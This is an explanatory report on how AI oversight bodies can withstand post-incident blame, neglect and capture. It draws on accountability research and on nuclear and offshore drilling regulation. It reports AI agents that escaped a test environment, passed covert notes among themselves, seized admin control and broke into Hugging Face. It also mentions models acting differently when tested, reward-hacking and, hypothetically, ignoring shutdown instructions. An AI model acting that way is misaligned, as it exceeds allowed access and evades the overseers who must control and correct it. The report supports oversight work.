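# How AI oversight bodies can be designed to survive scrutiny after failures, neglect and bad incentives

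## What is an AI oversight body, and what can weaken it?

An AI oversight body is an organisation or committee whose job is to check the decisions of people who develop or deploy artificial intelligence. Some belong to governments, some sit inside the companies, and others are private firms or non-profits that a company allows to inspect it. They spend most of their effort on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems. For instance, they examine whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it will break into other people's computers while working on an innocent task.

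Almost all AI oversight bodies are new. Britain opened its government institute in November 2023, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up something like it. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, said in an interview published in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that it was needed because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

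An AI oversight body can stop doing its job while keeping its name, offices and legal mandate. It may come under attack after an accident, it may lose funding and attention, or its reviewers may come to depend on the people they review.

### The kinds of body

A government testing centre studies models and reports what it finds, but it cannot give orders. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) said in mid-2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It often gets a model before the public does. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic kept its Mythos model off the market because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. According to The Star, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. The American counterpart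 to UK AISI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

A regulator has legal powers. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission created it by a decision of January 2024, but its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

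Companies also set up their own overseers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of board members, and the company announced in September 2024 that the committee would have authority to delay model releases. Outside evaluators are a looser group. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour among other things, works on frontier models by agreement with their developers.

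The licensed private verifier, a company that a government authorises to certify AI developers for a fee, is still mostly a proposal. A similar idea, suggested by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reached the White House in July 2026. He proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling in the United States, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

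### The ladder of powers

Oversight bodies vary widely in what they may do about a decision they think is wrong. Their powers can be ranked in five levels. At the lowest, a body can see documents, test results or the model itself. At the second, it can publish what it saw. At the third, it can recommend a change, which the developer is free to ignore. At the fourth, it can require the developer to respond to an objection before going ahead. At the highest, it has stop authority, the power to halt a training run, a release or a deployment.

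| Body | How it gets to see a model | Highest rung | What stands behind that rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The developer agrees | Recommend | Its technical reputation |
| EU AI Office | Legal demand, since August 2026 | Stop | Fines on the developer |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Briefings from the company's managers | Stop | The company's own rules |
| Outside evaluator, such as Apollo Research | Agreement with the developer | Recommend | Whatever the agreement lets it publish |
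| Licensed private verifier (proposed) | A condition of certification | Stop, if the state makes the certificate compulsory | The licensing law |

The European powers are the most extensive. Under *Article 91* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission may request documents and information from a developer, stating its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If that is not enough, the Office can evaluate the model directly and ask for access to it, including its source code, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion.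 The Office can also open a "structured dialogue" first, and the Commission can then make the developer's promises binding, which is about as close as the Act comes to requiring an answer.

In its first months of enforcement, the Commission used its weaker powers and spoke publicly about its strongest, recalling models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman who was asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new that Brussels had publicly mentioned recall in connection with actual events. By mid-October the Office was investigating OpenAI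 and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and lawyers were disputing how far the Act reaches.

UK AISI depends on developers' consent even for access to their models, the most basic power an oversight body needs. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a separate regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when harm appears. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group complains that UK AISI has world-class technical skill but no connection to anyone who can act on its findings.

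A company can choose to hold back its own model. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The delay is weak evidence about oversight, because OpenAI was equally free to release the model.

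A body's place on the ladder is also a poor measure of its influence. A body that asks questions early and often may change more than one that has a recall power but doesn't use it. The Commission opened cases against several large online platforms soon after an earlier law, the Digital Services Act, began to apply to them in 2023. None of those cases led to a fine within the first year, but Christoph thinks the platforms began to take compliance more seriously once the Commission started asking questions.

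### Who depends on whom

The underlying difficulty is what economists call the principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) gives a job to another (the agent), who knows more about the work and has their own interests. For example, a house buyer who relies on a surveyor cannot tell a careful survey from a hasty one until the roof leaks. The problem is worse if the surveyor got the job through the seller and hopes for more referrals.

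In AI oversight, the public is the buyer, the overseer is the surveyor and the developer is the seller. The overseer acts for the public but needs things that the developer controls, starting with information. When two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU learned of it from a company blog post. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained publicly about this, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The EU's AI Office could not yet use its enforcement powers, which took effect days later. The Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which gives it at least one source of information inside the companies that management does not control.

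Losing access to models can also weaken an oversight body. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies usually grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, so an overseer can evaluate only what it is allowed to see. Governments can restrict access as well. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take access for granted.

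Financial incentives can also weaken oversight. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues sort auditors by who chooses them. An auditor chosen by the firm it audits has a reason to be lenient, since leniency helps it win the next contract. If a public authority chooses instead, the wish to be hired again encourages good work, but public tendering is rigid and adapts more slowly than a private market. Stein and colleagues present these as idealised types drawn from research on auditing, and they add that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest anyway, for example because they also sell consulting. Credit rating agencies are a familiar example of the risk in letting firms choose. The companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and this arrangement undermined public trust in the 2008 crisis.

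The public has little evidence for judging an overseer. A year without a disaster may mean that the reviewers were good or that everyone was lucky, and checking their reports would take the expertise the public hired them for. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) borrows three conditions for accountability from political theory: someone can observe the conduct, someone can demand a justification for it, and someone can impose consequences. Rost applies these conditions to the arrangements that govern AI, but they apply equally to the overseers. A testing centre that keeps its findings confidential would struggle to meet the first condition.

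### Independence, capture and neglect

Formal independence is the independence that a law, charter or contract gives overseers through its rules on who can appoint, remove, pay and instruct them. Actual independence is the degree to which overseers in practice reach and publish findings that those with power over them dislike. A lawyer can assess formal independence by reading the documents, but actual independence can be observed only when there is an unwelcome finding.

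Neither of the two main public bodies in Europe, the EU's AI Office and UK AISI, has much formal independence. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) describe three ways the EU could have arranged enforcement: inside the Commission, in an agency at arm's length from it, or in a mixture of both, which they prefer. The AI Office is part of the Commission. The Commission therefore decides whether to fine American AI developers while also having to deal with President Trump, who threatened "a very big price" in July 2026 after Brussels announced a fine on Google. Similarly, UK AISI is a research organisation within a government department, according to the page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

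The institute's actual independence is harder to judge. At the end of November 2026, it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Developers probably didn't welcome that finding, but it suited the government, which funds the institute, because the prime minister was calling for international action on AI at the same time. A finding that would embarrass the government would be a stronger test of the institute's independence.

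Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Money, careers, information or a shared outlook can cause it, even without bribery. For example, a reviewer who has spent five years reading one company's documents, written in that company's vocabulary, and has former colleagues on its staff may sincerely come to share its view of which risks are serious.

Neglect means that a body loses its capacity to work, without anyone deciding to abolish it, because its posts are unfilled, its budget is small, its powers are unused or its reports are unread. It tends to start in details that get little attention, such as staffing. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the 2027 EU budget. The policy group Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, thinks that supervising general-purpose models will take at least 160 people by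 2030.

### Three pressures on one office

Scrutiny increases after an incident, when legislators and journalists ask who let it happen and overseers begin to think about how each decision will look afterwards. Neglect sets in when attention fades. Adverse incentives reward a reviewer for going easy, through pay, career or access, and they operate whether or not the public is paying attention. These pressures need different remedies, since a bigger budget does nothing about a reviewer who wants a job at the company under review. But the same body can face one after another, as an invented case shows.

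A hypothetical Model Testing Office has forty staff, a director whose fixed term no minister can cut short, and the power to delay a release. It approves an AI agent that later deletes the appointment records of several hospitals. A parliamentary inquiry spends the summer trying to find out who signed the approval. The office responds with a longer checklist, and its reviewers learn to list every doubt, large or small, in an annex so that nobody can accuse them of missing one.

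Over the next three quiet years, no minister reads the annexes, which run to hundreds of pages. Eighteen people leave and the finance ministry lets their posts lapse. The remaining twenty-two staff cannot finish the office's own tests in time, so the office starts to rely on the developer's results and borrows two of the developer's engineers to interpret them. One of the remaining reviewers has applied for a job at the developer. When the next model sometimes ignores an instruction to shut down, the office describes the result as "within the expected range". The statute has not changed, and the director still has a fixed term and the power to delay a release.

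### Why look at banks, aircraft, reactors and chimneys

No AI oversight body is old enough to have been through all of that. In December 2026, the AI Office had held its powers for four months. Older regulated industries have been through it several times and left records. Banking has auditors and rating agencies paid by those they assess. Aviation and nuclear power have accident inquiries, and regulators that had to keep working for decades afterwards. Pollution control has field experiments in which researchers changed who paid the inspector and observed how the reports changed.

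Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when the possible harm was grave and uncertain, the checks were costly and the information was sensitive. The researchers therefore suggest that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, far more than a safety team of 38. They call this a rough first estimate, and their study describes how industries arrange their audits without measuring whether those arrangements work.

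Lessons about money, careers and attention should apply to AI fairly well because they concern people, but lessons about inspection apply less well, partly because AI changes so quickly. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above that trend (Narayan (2026), *Artificial intelligence update*, drawing on UK AISI's tests). That is roughly a fivefold increase in a year. Aircraft, by contrast, change little in the several years a regulator can take to write a rule.

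Nguyen and colleagues also say there is no settled science of frontier assessment. They point out that models reach top scores on the standard tests, results come without error bars, and a certificate issued one day is weak evidence about a system that changes the next. Some models also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and Rost argues that full access to a model's internals does not solve this problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly ran cleaner when their software recognised an emissions test. But engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could find it and hold the company responsible, whereas a model can learn this behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

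The difficulty applies more to frontier models than to AI in general. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, most of them narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong, but notes that this is one analyst's judgement.

Finally, most of the experts work for the AI companies. UK AISI has recruited well, but at salaries below the private sector's, and Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators who could assess a frontier model as even smaller than the AI Office's own small unit. An aviation authority that falls out with one airline can hire from dozens of others or from the air force, but an AI oversight body has fewer alternatives because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and those are the companies it reviews.

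## How does scrutiny after a failure change the way overseers behave?

The inquiry into the fictional Model Testing Office made its reviewers better at protecting themselves but not at finding dangerous models. Psychologists have studied whether real people react this way to accountability, which they define as the expectation of having to justify one's judgements to somebody. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a 2019 review, covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. The most common finding in these experiments is that accountable people take longer to decide. Whether they also decide better depends largely on when they learn that they will have to justify the decision and who they must justify it to.

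### When having to answer makes people think

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research up to that time and concluded that people think hardest and most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, want accuracy, care more about how people reached a judgement than about what they concluded, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Few real arrangements meet all these conditions. In an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Philip Tetlock said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

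An earlier experiment shows why timing and audience matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four disputed issues, including the death penalty and a nuclear weapons freeze. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with a stranger, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and others did so afterwards.

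People who knew the stranger's politics moved their stated opinions closer to the stranger's views. Those who did not know, and had not yet taken a position, wrote the most complex thoughts and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already taken a position spent their effort justifying it, which psychologists call defensive bolstering.

In a public inquiry after an accident, reviewers must answer for an approval they signed months ago, and they already know what the audience thinks of it. One would therefore expect them to defend that approval and to lean towards whatever the inquiry wants in their next decision. A reviewer who knows in advance that an expert panel will question every approval, including those that turn out well, is in a much better position.

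Most of this evidence comes from students who had nothing at stake, and the results from working professionals are mixed. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 experiment with the staff of several advertising agencies, found that accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over accurate information. In an experiment reported by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, professional regulators judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability appeared to improve their recall and to stop them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. The second result matters more for oversight bodies because the participants were regulators, but they too were working on an exercise and did not have to answer to an angry legislature.

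### A bad result makes the decision look worse

Investigators also know how a decision turned out, which the reviewer did not know when making it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments on how this knowledge affects people's opinion of a decision. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the doctor had the same information in both versions.

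Across all matched cases, students rated the successful version higher 44 percent of the time and the failed version higher 9 percent of the time. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had also shown the bias.

The students may have suspected that the doctor knew more than the description said, so the third experiment used bets on a roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man's decision to give up a guaranteed $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300 scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In the fourth experiment, people also predicted that a doctor would be less competent in future if the outcome had been bad.

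In the fifth experiment, each of 111 students read about a classmate who drew a card from one of two decks, won or lost money for both of them, and then drew from the other deck. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards and the other had an unknown mixture. Losing with the unknown deck is a good reason to switch and winning with it is a reason to stay, so the losers who switched had decided better than the winners who switched. The students still showed the bias. Thirteen became more willing to let a winner choose for them and only one became less willing. For losers, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

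Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online. Each person read only one ending, as a member of an inquiry would. Ratings differed between the endings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study, though the designs are not strictly comparable. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

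Suppose a reviewer of AI models correctly approves 25 releases, each with a 4 percent chance of a serious incident and benefits that justify the risk. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64 percent. A good reviewer will therefore probably face an inquiry, and its members will probably underrate the reviewer's judgement.

Outcomes can still be relevant to judging a decision, and Baron and Hershey do not conclude otherwise. If an outsider cannot tell what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, so it is reasonable to open an inquiry after a disaster. Outcomes are also useful evidence across a series of similar decisions. If the same reviewer's 25 approvals led to eight incidents, the 4 percent estimates were almost certainly wrong.

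### Blame can move the threshold without improving the tests

Repeated blame can make an agency alternate between missing threats and raising false alarms. American intelligence agencies were blamed for missing the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this pattern "accountability ping-pong". After missing a threat, an agency issues warnings more readily and raises more false alarms. Critics then fault it for the false alarms, so it issues fewer warnings until it misses another threat.

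Their argument uses signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well someone can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones and how much evidence they want before raising the alarm. Suppose a testing office reviews 100 models, ten of them dangerous. It stops six of the dangerous models and wrongly stops five of the 90 harmless ones. After a scandal, it demands less evidence before stopping a model. It now stops nine of the dangerous models, but also 26 of the harmless ones. On the theory's standard assumptions, the office's ability to tell the models apart has not changed. To stop nine dangerous models and only five harmless ones, it would need better tests.

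The new threshold may still be the right one if a missed danger does far more harm than a delayed product. But that is a value judgment, and an office that makes it under attack may reverse it when the next critics complain about delays. Tetlock and Mellers also expect an agency in this position to set up departments mainly to look responsible, and to obscure its track record so that critics have less to attack. They concede that nobody knows how accurate the intelligence agencies are or how much they could improve.

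### How officials avoid blame

Political scientists have described the same behaviour in governments. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Kent Weaver argued that politicians usually care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood extended the argument to public servants and organisations in *The Blame Game* (2011). Many of the tactics they list would be available to an AI oversight body.

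Paperwork is usually the easiest way for overseers to protect themselves from blame. Reviewers who turn out to be wrong can defend themselves more easily if they followed a protocol than if they relied on judgement. Some protocols prevent mistakes, as pilots' checklists do, but those adopted for defence mostly prove that the reviewer went through the steps, and following them takes time away from examining the model.

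Overseers then move responsibility elsewhere. An office can pass a decision to a committee so that no one person signs it, hire a contractor to run the tests, or describe its role as purely advisory. A government testing centre can say that it only evaluates models and that developers decide whether to release them, while the developer can say that the government tested the model. Both statements may be true, but together they leave nobody responsible for the risk.

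Finally, an office can avoid hard cases. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people whether a drug with dangerous side effects should be on the American market. Participants who expected to justify their answers were especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else if the drug was not yet on sale, even though it would save many more people than it killed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that the US Food and Drug Administration similarly worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about keeping out a helpful one, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. People harmed by an approved drug can go to the newspapers, but those who die waiting for a drug seldom know that it would have saved them.

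This research suggests that an AI oversight body with stop authority will become too cautious after a scandal. Most AI oversight bodies lack that authority, and for them the safest course may be to look less closely. A testing centre that never tests for a dangerous ability has no finding to defend if the ability later causes harm. This is an inference from the drug research, and nobody has yet tested it on AI evaluators.

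### Disasters as openings for reform

Blame can help by forcing action on problems that specialists have complained about for years. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, uncommon and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The AI agent break-ins of 2026 fit most of that description.

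In Birkland's account, a disaster puts a neglected problem on the agenda. Groups that already wanted change gain attention and allies, while those who benefit from the existing rules try to present the disaster as a one-off. The outcome depends on how well each side has organised, and attention soon fades. Congress, for instance, had argued about oil spill liability for roughly fifteen years before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

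In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland warned that a new law does not prove that anyone has learned from an event. Legislators who act quickly tend to adopt existing proposals, whether or not those proposals address the cause.

### Separating promotion from safety

One proposal that is nearly always available is to move safety regulation out of the office that promotes the industry. The United States and Japan have done this for nuclear power, and the United States has also done it for offshore drilling.

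The American split between promoting and regulating nuclear power came first, and no disaster caused it. A 1954 law had the Atomic Energy Commission both encourage civilian nuclear power and license reactors. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing the commission of playing down safety doubts, notably about whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its promotional work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

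The regulators at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came from the old Atomic Energy Commission, and they kept their habits. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated, led by John Kemeny, found that some of the old philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC's practices.

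The separation lasted on paper for half a century, but it has weakened since 2024. That year Congress told the NRC to amend its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump, who wants to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026, and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the dismissal was without cause.

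Trump also had the Department of Energy set up a programme to approve some test reactors itself, outside NRC licensing, aiming to have at least three running by 4 July 2026. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors without publishing them. A department that promotes nuclear power is therefore again judging the safety of some reactors. In his order, Trump defends the changes by arguing that the NRC guarded against remote risks and ignored the downsides of not building. Viscusi and Zeckhauser make much the same complaint about drug approval, so the argument deserves an answer. Excessive caution may justify changing the NRC's standards, but it is a weak reason to let a department that promotes nuclear power apply them.

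A single agency, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and inspected their rigs. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in the agency's royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil company employees and had taken drugs and had sex with some of them. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. Within a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency split into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue.

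These offices were still separate at the end of 2025, but the new safety bureau was slow to improve. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2016 that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The Interior Department tightened its rules on well control that year and loosened them in 2019 under a new administration. The leasing and safety bureaus also report to the same secretary. Salazar split the agency by order and Congress never wrote the split into law, so a later secretary could reverse much of it by order.

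Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency after the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011. The old agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2012 a commission appointed by parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. That September a new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened under the environment ministry, with five commissioners whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. The law also restricts transfers of its staff back to the ministries that promote nuclear power.

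The authority has since made decisions that the industry disliked. In November 2024 it refused permission to restart the Tsuruga 2 reactor, its first such refusal, because the owner could not rule out an active fault underneath. The industry ministry has regained some influence, however. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' working lives from the authority's safety law to one that the ministry administers. The authority's commissioners had accepted the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific or technical knowledge justified it.

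Separating the regulator from the office that promotes the industry seems worthwhile, since it gave Japan a regulator that could say no. But the conflict between growth and safety then moves up to whoever oversees both offices, which in these cases was a president, a cabinet secretary and a parliament. AI bodies don't yet have even this separation. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business, and both UK AISI and the EU's AI Office sit inside institutions that also want a larger AI industry at home.

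### Judging the decision by what was known

If people overreact to bad results, an inquiry should judge a decision by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest that when a decision turns out badly, it may help to analyse it again from the decision-maker's point of view. The inquiry would then ask which test results the reviewer had seen, how likely an incident was given those results, and whether approval was reasonable at that level of risk.

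Laboratory experiments offer some support for judging people on how they decide rather than on their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which people who answered for their process searched for information more thoroughly, estimated probabilities more accurately and were less likely to keep spending on something that was failing. Targets for results are also easy to manipulate. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers) describes managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. They produced steady growth by changing shipment dates and paying early for services, at a cost to the company.

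But Patil and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about real organisations from these experiments. Participants usually had to think for themselves because they did not know which procedures their evaluators favoured, whereas a regulator's employees know the approved procedure and can follow it without thinking. The experimenters may also have treated participants judged on process with more respect, for instance by inviting them to explain themselves in an interview, which could account for part of the benefit.

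A more serious objection is that the rule can excuse the negligent. A reviewer who never ran a test can truthfully say they did not know what it would have shown. Reviewers also control much of the evidence about what they knew. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people judging them, and after an accident almost everyone involved has that motive.

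If a reviewer writes a record before the decision, an inquiry into a later failure does not have to guess what the reviewer knew, and can ask whether a competent reviewer would have looked further. The record would list the evidence the reviewer had, the tests nobody ran and why, any objections from colleagues, and an estimate of the chance of serious harm. Somebody outside the office should keep a dated copy. Ignorance is a poor defence when the record shows that the reviewer skipped a cheap and obvious test for no good reason.

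Reviewers can also write such a record defensively, as the Model Testing Office's annexes showed. A reviewer who lists forty doubts can point to one of them after almost any failure. A numerical estimate gives less protection because others can check it against results. If an office estimates a 4 percent risk of an incident for each of 100 approvals, about four incidents should follow. If the estimates are right and the incidents are independent, the chance of twelve or more is below one in a thousand, so twelve would be very hard to attribute to bad luck.

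AI overseers will have trouble collecting enough cases for this. Only a few companies release frontier models, each model differs from the last, and if an office holds a model back, no one learns whether it would have done harm. For some years, an inquiry will have to judge most approvals one at a time from the written reasoning, and it will need members who could have done the review themselves.

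## What did the AI agent break-ins of 2026 do to AI oversight?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as by running programs, and can work for hours without a person approving each step. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had also broken into other organisations' systems. By December, outside researchers, a United Nations panel, American regulators and the White House had all responded, but few of them created a duty that would outlast public interest in the case.

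### Nine weeks of warnings

In its technical report, OpenAI traced the trouble to a training exercise on 8 May. It had unintentionally set an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files without internet access. The agent kept trying and looked for a way online through an internal service meant only to supply software. Within a week, other agents that should have been working separately were leaving one another notes on that service. By 26 May, some had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and going online without permission.

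On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board and another route to the internet.

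Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about suspicious activity in OpenAI's research systems led the company to its agents. It connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI stopped training and running the main model, an internal research prototype, on 25 July, and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

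The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), although other OpenAI staff had seen it in late May and again on 27 June.

Judged by what staff knew at the time, the 27 June decision is debatable. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so strange activity was unsurprising, and nobody at OpenAI had yet noticed an attack on an outside company. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. Responders knew by then that agents had taken over an internal system, and OpenAI set agents to work on the same kind of test two days later.

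Most existing checks also did not cover the incident. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, but the harm happened during testing, and the company never intended to release the main model. A body that examines models shortly before release would have examined this one too late or not at all.

### What OpenAI admitted

AI executives soon demanded more details. On 24 July, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting a review with outside advisers and "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", and would publish a technical report. OpenAI published the report on 26 August.

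OpenAI conceded that it had not monitored the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during these tests, although it already did so for many of its models. It had also left out the instructions and safeguards that it uses in its public products. In later tests of the same kind, it found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also found that one of the training runs for the main model had reinforced increasingly complex cheating.

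OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since the company had tuned its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI was also unsure how much blame to accept. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post the same day it changed "could" to "should".

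Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents. It also left out the examples of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's account was a few pages shorter but contained more technical evidence.

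OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the attack. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when the staff on call let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

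Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the new rules work. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a stop authority counts for little until someone has used it or tested it in front of an independent observer. They would rather a company admit that it has never stopped anything than publish a description of its process.

### An outside review on the company's terms

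OpenAI also asked two outside groups to study what the agents had done: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their findings appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is useful evidence about oversight because the investigators described in detail the terms they worked under.

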